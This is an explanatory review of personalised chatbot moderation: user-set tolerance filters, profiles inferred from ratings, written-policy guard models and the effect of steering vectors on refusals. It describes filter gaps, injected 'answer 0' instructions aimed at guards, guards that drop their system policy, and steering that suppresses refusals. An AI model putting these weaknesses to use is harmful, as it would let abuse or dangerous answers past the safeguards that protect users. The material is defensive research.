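Participants rated the recourse system as more usable but less controllable than the fixed filter. On a five-point agreement scale, it scored 0.81 points lower on whether the chatbot "allows me to modify its responses" and 0.72 points lower on whether modifying a response was easy. Both confidence intervals exclude zero.

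Chien and colleagues suggest that the mechanism raised expectations of control that the chatbot failed to meet. This fits the mechanism's design, which let more replies through the filter but left the model unchanged. Some participants complained that the model kept replying in Chinese or in memes, which they could not have stopped by answering a question about toxic phrases.

But the fixed filter didn't let anyone modify a reply either, so if participants had judged only what each system could do, both ratings should have been equally low. Raised expectations would explain the gap, since a question about future replies may give the impression that the chatbot itself will change. Another possible explanation is that participants often reworded their questions to get around the fixed filter's blocks, which may have felt like modifying the chatbot's answers. The recourse system gave them fewer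 blocks to work around.

The pilot can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure expectations. A follow-up could tell half the participants that their choices affect only the filter. If expectations are the cause, the gap should shrink in that group.

These users felt they had less control, even though setting their own tolerance gave them more say over what they saw. A deployer that judged such a setting only by asking people how much control they felt might remove a feature that worked.

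### An approved phrase in a hostile sentence

Suppose a chatbot writes "Queer people organised the city's first Pride march." The phrase "queer people" scores 0.5, so the user gets a preview, opens the reply and approves the phrase. Later in the conversation, the chatbot writes "Queer people should not be allowed near schools."

Because the user approved "queer people" in the sentence about a march, the system no longer scores that phrase in either sentence. In the second, it also deletes common words, which on many standard lists include "should", "not" and "be". That leaves "queer people allowed near schools", which has lost its hostile meaning. The remaining two-word phrases, "people allowed", "allowed near" and "near schools", are unlikely to score high, so the user's approval has helped a call to keep queer people away from schools get through.

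The three-word phrase "queer people allowed" might still be flagged. The algorithm doesn't specify whether approving a phrase also exempts longer phrases that contain it. If it does, the hostile sentence probably passes. Otherwise, the user may have to approve "queer people organised", "queer people founded" and so on separately, and the exemption saves little effort. The fixed limit at 0.7 doesn't solve this because it uses the same phrase scores.

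Scoring the whole sentence would catch more hostile uses, but it would also bring back some of the false positives that the user was trying to remove. A more cautious design could apply the approval to one reply only, or ask again when the rest of the sentence differs a lot from the one the user approved, but users would have to answer more questions either way.

Declining a preview has the opposite problem. A user who doesn't want to read one insult loses every later reply that contains the same phrase, including a history of the insult. Nobody in the pilot declined a preview, so this problem did not occur.

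### Inferring tolerance from ratings

Each preview interrupts the conversation. A system could avoid this by inferring people's tolerance from their past behaviour. Several researchers have tried this with PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. PRISM links each rating to the person who gave it, so researchers can build a profile of every participant.

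Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, did this for Perspective API's six categories. A user's weight for a category is the average toxicity of the replies they rated, with disliked replies counting more:

weight = Σ (dislike × toxicity) / Σ dislike, where dislike = 1 − rating/100

The thesis then applies guided decoding to Llama-3.1-8B, penalizing each category separately in proportion to the user's weight for it. If a user has a weight of 0.03 for identity attacks and 0.01 for profanity, the penalty for an identity attack score is three times the penalty for an equal profanity score.

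To measure success, Coroi compared the toxicity scores of each new reply with those of the reply the same user had accepted in PRISM. Three versions of the method reduced the average difference by 15% to 21%. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by less than one percentage point, but the model wrote at about half its normal speed.

The percentage improvements reflect small absolute changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.0107 before steering, and the best version reduced it to 0.0085. Probably no reader would notice the difference. That version's improvement also varied from 7% to 31% across three samples of 200 prompts.

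Coroi also tested whether the reductions followed each user's own weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Among 137 cases with enough toxicity to reduce, the median similarity between a user's weights and the reductions was 0.845. When Coroi paired the reductions with the weights of randomly chosen other users, the median was still 0.765. Most of the alignment therefore comes from what users have in common, and personalisation adds a statistically significant but small gain of about 0.08.

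### When a profile measures exposure

The weights have a deeper problem, which Coroi acknowledges. They rise when a user dislikes toxic replies, but also when a user simply sees more of them. Consider two users who have each rated two replies:

| | Toxicity of the replies | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.40 and 0.10 | 50 and 50 | 0.25 |
| User B | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0 and 100 | 0.04 |

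User A gave both replies the same rating, which does not suggest that toxicity matters to them. User B gave the more toxic reply the lowest possible rating and the less toxic reply the highest. Yet A's weight is about six times B's, because A saw more toxic replies.

One version of the method uses the weights in two conflicting ways. It treats a high weight as a sign of sensitivity when choosing which categories to suppress. But it also switches off the steering for users whose average weight is above 0.03, on the grounds that they have accepted more toxic replies in the past, which treats a high weight as a sign of tolerance.

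The ratings are also weak evidence about toxicity, because PRISM's designers were mainly interested in how helpful replies were. A user may have given a reply 20 points because it was wrong or dull. Coroi found that accepted and rejected replies typically differed in toxicity by less than 0.01, and that an attempt to learn the best steering strength for each prompt failed.

In a companion thesis, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, Slanina (2026) used similar profiles but did not change how the model generates text. The model writes eight replies, and a scorer picks the one that best fits the user's profile. Personalisation is easy to test this way because the same eight replies can be scored again with someone else's profile. Four scorers reduced the error by 23% to 28%. With the simplest scorer, however, another user's profile, chosen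 at random, gave almost the same average error as the user's own (0.0144 against 0.0143), and a single average profile for all users did slightly better than either.

A more specific measure did show a personal effect. In the categories where users seemed most sensitive, Slanina counted how often the chosen reply was more toxic than the one the user had preferred in PRISM. This happened 41.2% of the time with the user's own profile and 44.5% with a random one. Slanina also checked the exposure problem directly and concluded that the weights mostly reflect how much toxic text a person saw and, to a modest degree, how the person reacted to it.

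Both theses are careful undergraduate work, useful as feasibility tests and as warnings about measurement, but they use one dataset and models from one family, and neither had users judge whether the new replies were better. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same students and others, has the same weakness. It compared seven methods and found error reductions of 28% to 47%. The best method, a prompt with a safety instruction and a few examples, was among the least personalised. It mostly made replies milder for everyone, which reduced the error because most of the replies that users preferred were already mild.

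### Asking users or guessing

Inferring users' preferences saves them work, but it can also change the content of an answer without their knowledge. In one of Coroi's examples, a user asked why people hate Donald Trump. The unsteered model's answer mentioned "racist, sexist, and xenophobic language". The steered model had a profile of the user as sensitive to insults, and its answer mentioned inflammatory language that some people saw as divisive. These are different political claims, and the user hadn't asked for either version. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that inferred preferences can reinforce themselves, and that profiles can pull people with unusual norms towards the average. Both problems are likely to affect people who reclaim slurs.

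A profile also reveals personal information about the user, since a high weight for identity attacks might hint at their religion or sexuality. Slanina argues that a real product would have to treat such profiles as sensitive data under European law and let users inspect and delete them.

Stated preferences avoid some of these problems, since the user knows what they asked for and can change it. But people can't always say in advance what will bother them. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* describes a system that helps by discussing the filter with the user.

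In that 2025 study, one participant set up a filter for antisemitism and later asked for one for xenophobia. The system displayed a prompt about whether the new filter should revise the old one. Participants then tried different levels and adjusted them after seeing the effect.

### Whether people use the settings

Social media offers more evidence about personal settings than chatbots do. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, cite a survey of 983 American internet users in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech. Using a setting takes more effort than choosing it in a survey, however, so some of these respondents might not use one.

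*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports on a trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The site hid some offensive comments by default and gave users a switch to show them, but users used the switch in fewer than 1% of the cases in which it appeared.

In the DeepMind pilot, by contrast, participants opened every hidden reply. They had asked the chatbot a question and had to get past the preview to read the answer, whereas Nextdoor users could easily ignore the switch above other people's comments. Users' interest in the hidden text probably matters, and so does whether the system requires a decision. When a control is optional and easy to overlook, the default setting determines what nearly everyone sees.

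The interviews by Jhaver and colleagues help explain why people leave settings alone. The team gave 24 social media users a simulated feed with a toxicity switch, a word filter and two kinds of slider. Many participants were reluctant to filter strictly because they feared missing something important. Others didn't want the work of adjusting settings. One, who used social media to relax during lunch breaks, objected to "designing or customizing or engineering" for free.

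Participants also struggled to understand what they were setting. One moved a slider and couldn't see why the system treated one insult as worse than another. The same participant found little difference between neighbouring levels and thought three would work as well as five, so more levels don't necessarily give users more control. Example comments made the levels clearer, but they also showed people the kind of text they wanted to avoid, just as the chatbot's preview does. Word filters were easier to understand but took more work, since users had to think of every offensive word and its variant spellings. One participant also felt uncomfortable typing a slur just to block it.

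Some people noticed that filtering a reclaimed word such as the n-word might protect Black users from strangers but also hide their friendly conversations with each other. Jhaver and colleagues suggest letting users make exceptions for particular people or groups. This solution is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the same model writes every reply and belongs to none of these groups.

People who face frequent abuse may be more willing to put effort into setting their own filters. For *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of surveys with 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. The activists wanted filters they could check and reverse, such as a folder for reviewing hidden posts later. They favoured word and topic filters for comment sections, where they knew what kind of abuse to expect, and more automation for video feeds, where they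 didn't. Luther and colleagues still conclude that the labour required of users is a central constraint on such tools, and they recommend sensible defaults. The sample is small and mostly progressive, and the activists rated imagined features rather than using real ones.

Personal settings can therefore shift work onto the people most harmed by a filter's mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, the filter was three times as likely to block harmless replies to minority users as those to other users. With a recourse system, minority users would also have to answer about three times as many questions about harmless replies, unless their earlier approvals carried over.

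### Harm to people who didn't choose the setting

In 2021, Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool that filters abuse out of voice chat in video games. Its sliders let users choose to hear none, some, most or all of the abuse in categories such as misogyny. Many people were appalled that a company would offer racism and misogyny as adjustable settings, while others welcomed a way to silence abuse they heard constantly. Jhaver and colleagues note that Twitch, a video streaming service, had similar sliders without much protest. Twitch's labels describe how much the system filters out, whereas Bleep's described how much abuse the user wanted to hear.

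The main objection to personal settings is that they deal only with harm to the reader, and better labels don't change that. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled social media users, points out that other people can still see the posts one user has filtered out. Hiding a threat or false rumour from the user it targets may even make matters worse. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed a woman who had received rape threats and wanted to keep seeing them because they might warn her of danger offline.

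Hiding abuse doesn't seem to discourage it either. For half of the 100,000 users in a second Nextdoor trial, the site hid posts and comments that scored 0.70 or more on Perspective API. Their views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change in how often they visited the site, what else they read or how much they posted, including offensive posts. The trial was large enough to detect very small effects. It didn't measure whether users felt better, and because the site chose the filter, it doesn't show what happens when users choose their own.

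Interview participants generally accepted that some limits should apply to everyone. They agreed that platforms should remove calls to violence, even for users willing to read them. Jhaver et al. and Luther et al. both argue that personal settings should add to a platform's own moderation, not replace it.

Unlike a public post, a chatbot's reply at first reaches only one person. If an adult wants a frank history of a slur, or a novel with foul-mouthed characters, it's hard to name anyone else the reply would harm. The case for letting users set their own tolerance is therefore stronger for chatbots than for social media. That case weakens when the user plans to send the text to someone. A user with a high tolerance might ask for a string of insults about a classmate and post them in a group chat, though the classmate never agreed to that setting. A toxicity filter would give the insults the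 same score whether they were meant for a novel or for the classmate.

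## Can users or businesses write the moderation rule themselves?

Unlike a threshold, a written rule can treat a novelist and a bully differently when both use the same insults, if the filter has enough of the conversation to tell them apart. Filters that apply such rules are called guard models. A guard model is a language model that takes a moderation policy in plain English and checks a text against it. Someone who wants a different standard can edit the policy instead of retraining a classifier.

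### From labelled examples to written policies

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier has no direct access to the policy behind its training labels and has to infer it from the examples.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) puts the moderation policy in the prompt. Meta's model receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, a conversation and a required output format. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories. The team fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,500 labelled examples. In some of them, they deleted every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories listed in the prompt.

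The evidence that Llama Guard adapts to new policies is modest. The team tested it on texts that OpenAI had labelled under OpenAI's categories, using a measure of precision and recall on which 1 is perfect. It scored 0.837 with its original policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. It did almost as well with its original policy as with OpenAI's categories, probably because most texts get the same label under both.

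Google's ShieldGemma model checks whether a text violates one principle at a time (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, *ShieldGemma*, 2024). The score is the probability of "Yes" as the first word of the model's answer, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The developers warn that the model may be overly conservative and may miss harm that depends on cultural context.

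### How gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a judgment

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, with weights that anyone can download. The deployer puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the text to be checked in the user message. The model writes its reasoning, at low, medium or high effort, and then gives its answer in the format the policy specifies, which can be just a 0 or 1, or a label with the number of the violated rule and a short explanation.

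OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends policies with instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and borderline examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. The guide also advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and to state which rule applies when two conflict.

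Users can't usefully adjust a threshold when the only outputs are 0 and 1. A policy can instead define grades, as the guide's sample spam policy does, and a deployer could let users choose which grades to see. Each grade would have a written description, which people may find easier to understand than a number.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the new models with three others: gpt-oss-120b (the larger of the two models they are based on), the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking, and Safety Reasoner (the company's internal guard). In the first test, each model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every label was right. The other columns give F1 scores on two public test sets.

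| Model | All labels right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The extra training helped, and a small guard model performed about as well as a much stronger general model. But the 46.3% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each answer had to satisfy.

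OpenAI states two main limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every text is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. The company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only relevant texts to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner can overrule a classifier that reacts to the word "queer", but it never receives a coded insult that the classifier misses.

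The written reasoning could also mislead a user who receives it as the reason for a block. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

The text being moderated might also contain instructions to the guard, such as "answer 0". OpenAI didn't test this directly, but it did test whether a user's message in a chat could make the models disobey the system message. The larger model obeyed the system message in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%. Both did worse than the gpt-oss models they were built from.

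### One sentence under two policies

Suppose a chatbot quotes a line from an oral history: "We were two old queers with a bookshop, and the whole street came to us for advice." A children's service and a community archive run the same guard model with different policies.

| | Children's service | Community archive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Flag any slur, even one that speakers use for themselves, unless the text explains the word | Allow slurs that speakers use for themselves or their own community, and flag slurs used to insult someone |
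| Correct label | 1 (violation) | 0 (no violation) |
| Reason | The sentence uses the word without explaining it | "We were" shows that the speaker is describing themselves |

Both labels are right, and no threshold on a single toxicity score could express the difference between the rules.

The archive's rule works only if the guard can identify the speaker. "Two old queers ran the bookshop" could come from a friend or from a hostile neighbour. The archive would need to include the speaker's identity with the text, or write a rule for cases where the speaker is unknown.

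Default policies are less clear on this. Llama Guard's original policy lists statements that "contain slurs" as inappropriate and makes no exception for self-description. ShieldGemma's policy forbids racial slurs but allows positive references to protected groups, so a slur used in self-description could be judged either way. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers six ready-made policies on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, but none on slurs, so the children's service would have to write its own.

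### A written policy for the model itself

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the written policy, called a safety config, to the model that writes the reply, rather than to a guard that can only judge it. In one example, a games company's config allows blood and dead bodies in its stories but not severed limbs.

Adding a config to an ordinary model's instructions had little effect. For example, a config for a public prosecutor allowed discussion of bias in how criminals choose victims, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused to discuss why a set of victims were all male students of colour.

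The team therefore trained models to follow configs. They sorted risky content into eight categories, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of allowed risks. They wrote each set out in ten ways, for a total of 2,560 configs. They paired every training prompt with four configs, some of which allowed what the prompt asked for. GPT-4o and a copy of it without safety training wrote various answers. Other models then recorded which risks each answer contained and whether it addressed the prompt.

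The team gave an answer a small penalty for each allowed risk it contained, a larger one for failing to address the prompt, and the largest for each forbidden risk. For example, if these penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3 and the prompt asks for a sword fight, a fight scene gets 0.1 when the config allows violence and 3 when it forbids it, while a refusal gets 1 in both cases. The scene is therefore the better answer only when the config allows violence. The team trained the model on 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers, first to imitate the better ones and then to prefer them to the worse ones.

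To score the result, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by 1 if it obeyed the config and by −1 if it didn't. A refusal scores 0, and a helpful answer that breaks the config scores below 0. The overall score is the average. (The printed formula divides only by the number of configs, but the reported scores make sense only as averages over prompts too.)

The larger of their two test sets has 3,200 prompts and eight configs, three of which involve risks left out of the training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

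| | Score | Helpful, obeys config | Helpful, breaks config |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar configs, before training | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Familiar configs, after training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New configs, before training | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| New configs, after training | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training more than doubled the useful answers, and the model also handled new configs, but violations rose too. By the score, this is a clear gain, because each violation cancels only one useful answer. On the familiar configs, training added 28.3 percentage points of useful answers and 3.2 points of violations, or about nine useful answers for each violation. A games company would probably accept that, but a children's service that considers one violation worse than nine lost answers would be better off with the untrained model.

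GPT-4o both supplied the training answers and graded this test, so the smaller test set, which people graded, is an important check. Professional safety testers wrote the smaller set's five configs and 200 prompts. The trained model gave helpful answers within the config 77% of the time and broke the config 8% of the time (16 answers). The best automatic alternative, a model that checked its own answers and replaced those it classified as unsafe, gave helpful answers within the config 64% of the time and broke it 19% of the time.

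Zhang and colleagues assume that only authorised people, such as a safety expert at the games company, supply configs. The model's provider reviews that person's config, changes it if necessary, and returns a version of the model with the config built into its instructions. Other users talk to that version and can't edit the organisation's config. The team wants to keep the adjustable model itself away from end users because a malicious user could write a config that permits anything.

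### Whether guard models follow the policy

A guard model that has learned to flag slurs may flag them even when the policy allows them. Researchers can test for this by keeping the text fixed and changing the rule. For 30% of the unsafe examples in one test set, *LPG* (2026) removes every rule that the example violates, so the correct answer becomes "safe". *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly pairs one image with policies that require opposite decisions.

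*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of the 2026 benchmarks for text. A model reads a long conversation and a policy and must list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke. The first level has about 16 separate rules per policy. The second adds exceptions and conditions, which bring the total to about 29 rules. The third rewrites everything using an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

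| Exactly right | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact agreement is a strict standard because a model that judged 16 rules independently, with 96% accuracy on each, would get the whole list right in only 0.96¹⁶ = 52% of cases. A filter that only has to show or block a reply would score higher than these figures. Language models also wrote the conversations and supplied the labels, though experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 have come out since.

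Most of the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% disappears when the testers pick out the context relevant to each rule and ask about one rule at a time, so the guard's main difficulty is combining many rules. But this takes about 29 model calls per conversation, and OpenAI already considers the guard expensive to run.

Two kinds of error also matter for reclaimed language. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and missed that the chatbot was quoting or rejecting a statement, which a history of the word "queer" does throughout. Models also applied exceptions because one phrase seemed to fit, even when the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. A model might make the same mistake with the archive's exception for self-description and allow a hostile speaker who begins with "we queers".

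### Rewording a policy without changing it

If a policy is the standard, two versions with the same meaning should produce the same judgments. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using general-purpose models that judged the actions of AI agents. Three human annotators confirmed that each rewritten policy kept its original meaning.

The team first reran identical prompts and found that up to 6.8% of verdicts changed. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed another 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the four small models, but caused no extra changes for a fifth, larger model, GPT-5.6-sol. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always towards "safe". The paper concludes that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength", but in its results, changing the policy had a much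 larger effect than reordering it. The models followed the policy, with some noise from its wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording the judged text can also change the verdicts of guard models, especially small ones.

A deployer can change a policy in seconds, but if it keeps no record of the old wording, its block rates before and after are no more comparable than Perspective's scores were across silent updates. It is safer to store the version number outside the prompt, along with the exact policy, the model's weights and the level of reasoning effort, because a version number inside the policy may change the verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version tags and review notes, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly towards "unsafe", although part of this was ordinary variation between runs.

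### Who gets to define toxicity

OpenAI states that "the developer always decides what policy to use". This helps a community archive run by the people whose language it preserves, because they deploy the classifier themselves and no longer have to accept a definition of toxicity from Jigsaw's raters. A member of the same community who uses a general chatbot gains nothing directly, because the company that runs the chatbot now defines toxicity instead of the company that built the classifier.

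This user may be worse off in one respect, because outsiders could test the one Perspective model that everyone shared, while thousands of companies may now each have a private policy with its own mistakes. A written policy is easier to read and dispute than a classifier's weights, and it can provide the explicit definition that Hartmann and colleagues want from a successor to Perspective, but only if the deployer publishes it.

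Users could write rules too, since writing a policy takes no programming. A chatbot might accept a line such as "I use 'queer' for myself, so don't block it" and add it to the company's policy. The company would want its own rules to override the user's in serious cases, so the user's line would become an exception inside a longer policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 2% of the *SafePyramid* cases with this structure exactly right. Checking the user's rule separately should work better, but the company would have to pay for an extra judgment on every reply.

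## Does steering a model weaken its safety training?

Editing a filter's policy doesn't change the model, so the model still refuses whatever its developer trained it to refuse. Controls that act on the model itself may not preserve those refusals. Developers teach refusal during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by rewarding answers that decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a crime. The activations that lead to a refusal also carry tone, length and format, so a change meant to adjust one of these can make the model less likely to refuse.

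This matters even in a product with a toxicity filter. A toxicity classifier would probably give a low score to a polite guide to stealing credit card details. Unless the product also has a guard model, the model's own refusal is the only protection.

### How a change of format can suppress a refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. Researchers find this direction the same way they find a toxicity direction, using harmful and harmless requests as the two groups of examples. Adding the direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

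Suppose a model's activations consist of just two numbers, one for brevity and one for refusal, and the model refuses when the second is above 4. A harmful request gives a refusal value of 5. The developer wants shorter answers and adds the steering vector (3, −2), built from examples of long and short replies. The vector lowers refusal because the short and long examples also happened to differ in refusal. Answers get shorter, but the refusal value drops to 3 and the model answers the harmful request.

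Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, measured this effect with 400 harmful requests. A vector meant to stop Llama-3-8B from refusing harmless requests cut those refusals from 2% to 0%, but harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. Another vector made Llama-2-7B write in JSON, a data format. Although this change is unrelated to safety, harmful answers rose from 0% to 11.5%.

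Both vectors changed the next-token probabilities most at the start of the reply. A vector that changes only the opening can change the whole answer, because a reply that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal and one that begins with a JSON bracket usually continues as data.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested more behaviours on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. With plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With adversarial prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, it raised the share by up to 57 points. Some vectors made the model safer.

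The best predictor of how much a steering vector weakened or strengthened safety was its cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which is −1 when the two are opposite. The brevity vector in the example above has a similarity of −2/√13, or about −0.55. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, cosine similarity explained 85% or more of the variation in safety effects between vectors. It explained almost none in the 3-billion-parameter model. These figures come from the type of adversarial prompt that showed the effect most clearly, so the relationship may be weaker for other types of prompt.

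### Removing the harmful part of a vector

To preserve refusals, a developer can delete the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. In the example, this changes (3, −2) to (3, 0), and the harmful request keeps its refusal reading of 5. In real models this helps only a little, because refusal depends on more than one direction and later layers can recreate what the developer removed.

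Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, have a program search for the direction to remove. If *v* is the original vector and *r* is a candidate direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

*v** = *v* − (*r*·*v*) *r*, stretched back to the length of *v*

The program starts with a random *r* and improves it using three kinds of prompt.

- On harmful requests, it tries to make words that open a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry", at least as likely as they are without steering.
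- On prompts that call for the steered behaviour, the corrected vector must produce nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original.
- On harmless requests that look harmful, the opening words of a refusal must not become likelier than they are without steering.

The first is the goal and the other two are limits. Each limit has a weight that increases while the vector violates that limit and decreases while it doesn't, so the developer doesn't have to balance the three by hand. One search takes about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

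The main experiments steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over the three behaviours and seven sets of prompts, six of them adversarial.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
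| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

In the worst combination of behaviour and prompts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.2% of harmful requests with the original vector and 8.3% with the corrected one. The original vectors increased harmful answers mostly under adversarial prompts. On plain harmful requests, they raised the share answered by only 0.6 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model, 1.4 for the larger one and 8.0 for Llama.

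The corrected vectors kept most of their intended effect. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, and the average change in score was 105% of the change with the original vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, 113% for Llama and 88% for Qwen2.5-14B. False refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly stayed within a few points of those with the original vectors.

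Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without any steering. Merely deleting a harmful component should have returned them to their starting point, but the toy model shows how the method can go further. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) from (3, −2) leaves (0.96, 0.72), which becomes about (2.9, 2.2) when stretched back to the original vector's length. The new vector still makes answers shorter, but it also pushes towards refusal, raising the harmful request's reading from 5 to 7.2. A harmless request's reading would rise from 2 to 4.2, and the model would refuse it too.

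The limit on false refusals is meant to prevent this. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the target behaviour fell below its unsteered level. They say the reduction in safety can be separated from the intended effect. Their results support this, but only for a search that constantly checks for side effects.

Ordinary users might be more likely to want a slider for conciseness. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector for shorter answers raised the average share of harmful answers from 24.5% to 32.5%. Correcting the vector lowered that share to 12.2% and made the answers slightly shorter. The original vector reduced harmful answers by 21 percentage points on one set of adversarial prompts but increased them by 26 on another, so a developer who tested only the first set would have thought the vector improved safety.

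A slider also changes the vector's strength. The program learned its corrections at half strength or less, but they still worked fairly well at one and a half times normal strength. At that strength, Llama gave harmful answers to plain requests 24.4 points more often than it did unsteered with the original vectors, and 2.9 points more often with the corrected ones. Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three behaviours, no combination of model, strength and prompts remained more than 5 points above the unsteered level after correction. But with the corrigibility vector at its strongest setting, Llama was still 12.5 points above that level on one set of prompts, down from 47.2 before correction.

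Each vector needs its own correction. When the team averaged the directions learned for the three behaviours and removed that average from a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the increase in harmful answers fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. A separate search for the sycophancy vector brought the share of harmful answers 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Running a search for each vector would be manageable for a company that offers a few fixed sliders, but slow for a service that builds a new vector for each user.

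### Leaving harmless prompts alone

Steering can also strengthen refusals, but adding the refusal direction to every prompt makes a model nearly useless. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a different correction for each prompt's activations *h*:

*h* → *h* + *λ*Δ*h*

Here *λ* sets the strength. The matrix should make Δ*h* zero for activations from harmless prompts and equal to the refusal direction for activations from harmful prompts.

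Suppose again that each activation has two numbers. Harmless prompts produce activations such as (4, 0) and (1, 0), with the second number always zero, while a harmful prompt produces (1, 2). A matrix that ignores the first number and multiplies the second by 1.5 would give the harmful prompt a push of (0, 3) and the harmless prompts no push, however high the steering strength.

The null space of a set of vectors is the set of directions in which none of them has a component. Activations from harmless prompts have at least a small component in most directions, so Sheng and colleagues take the roughly 60% of directions where those components are smallest and treat the components as zero. They restrict the matrix to these directions and then fit it to harmful prompts. This leaves harmless activations almost unchanged.

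They tested it with 100 harmful questions in seven adversarial versions. The scores for harmless tasks are averages over two mathematics tests, a test of general instructions and a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless tasks | Harmless tasks with a fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 91.9% | 67.1 → 67.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 97.3% | 77.6 → 75.9 | 19.7 |
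| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% → 98.2% | 63.8 → 62.4 | 2.4 |

The last column shows the effect of adding the same refusal direction to every prompt. This makes the model refuse nearly all the adversarial prompts, but it also ruins the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

AlphaSteer's main drawback is that it occasionally makes models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The share of these questions they answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Protection was also uneven, and Llama still refused only 63% of one type of adversarial prompt. The extra computation is small. For activations with 4,096 numbers, each steered layer needs about 17 million multiplications per token instead of about 4,000. Sheng and colleagues call this negligible compared with the rest of the model's computation.

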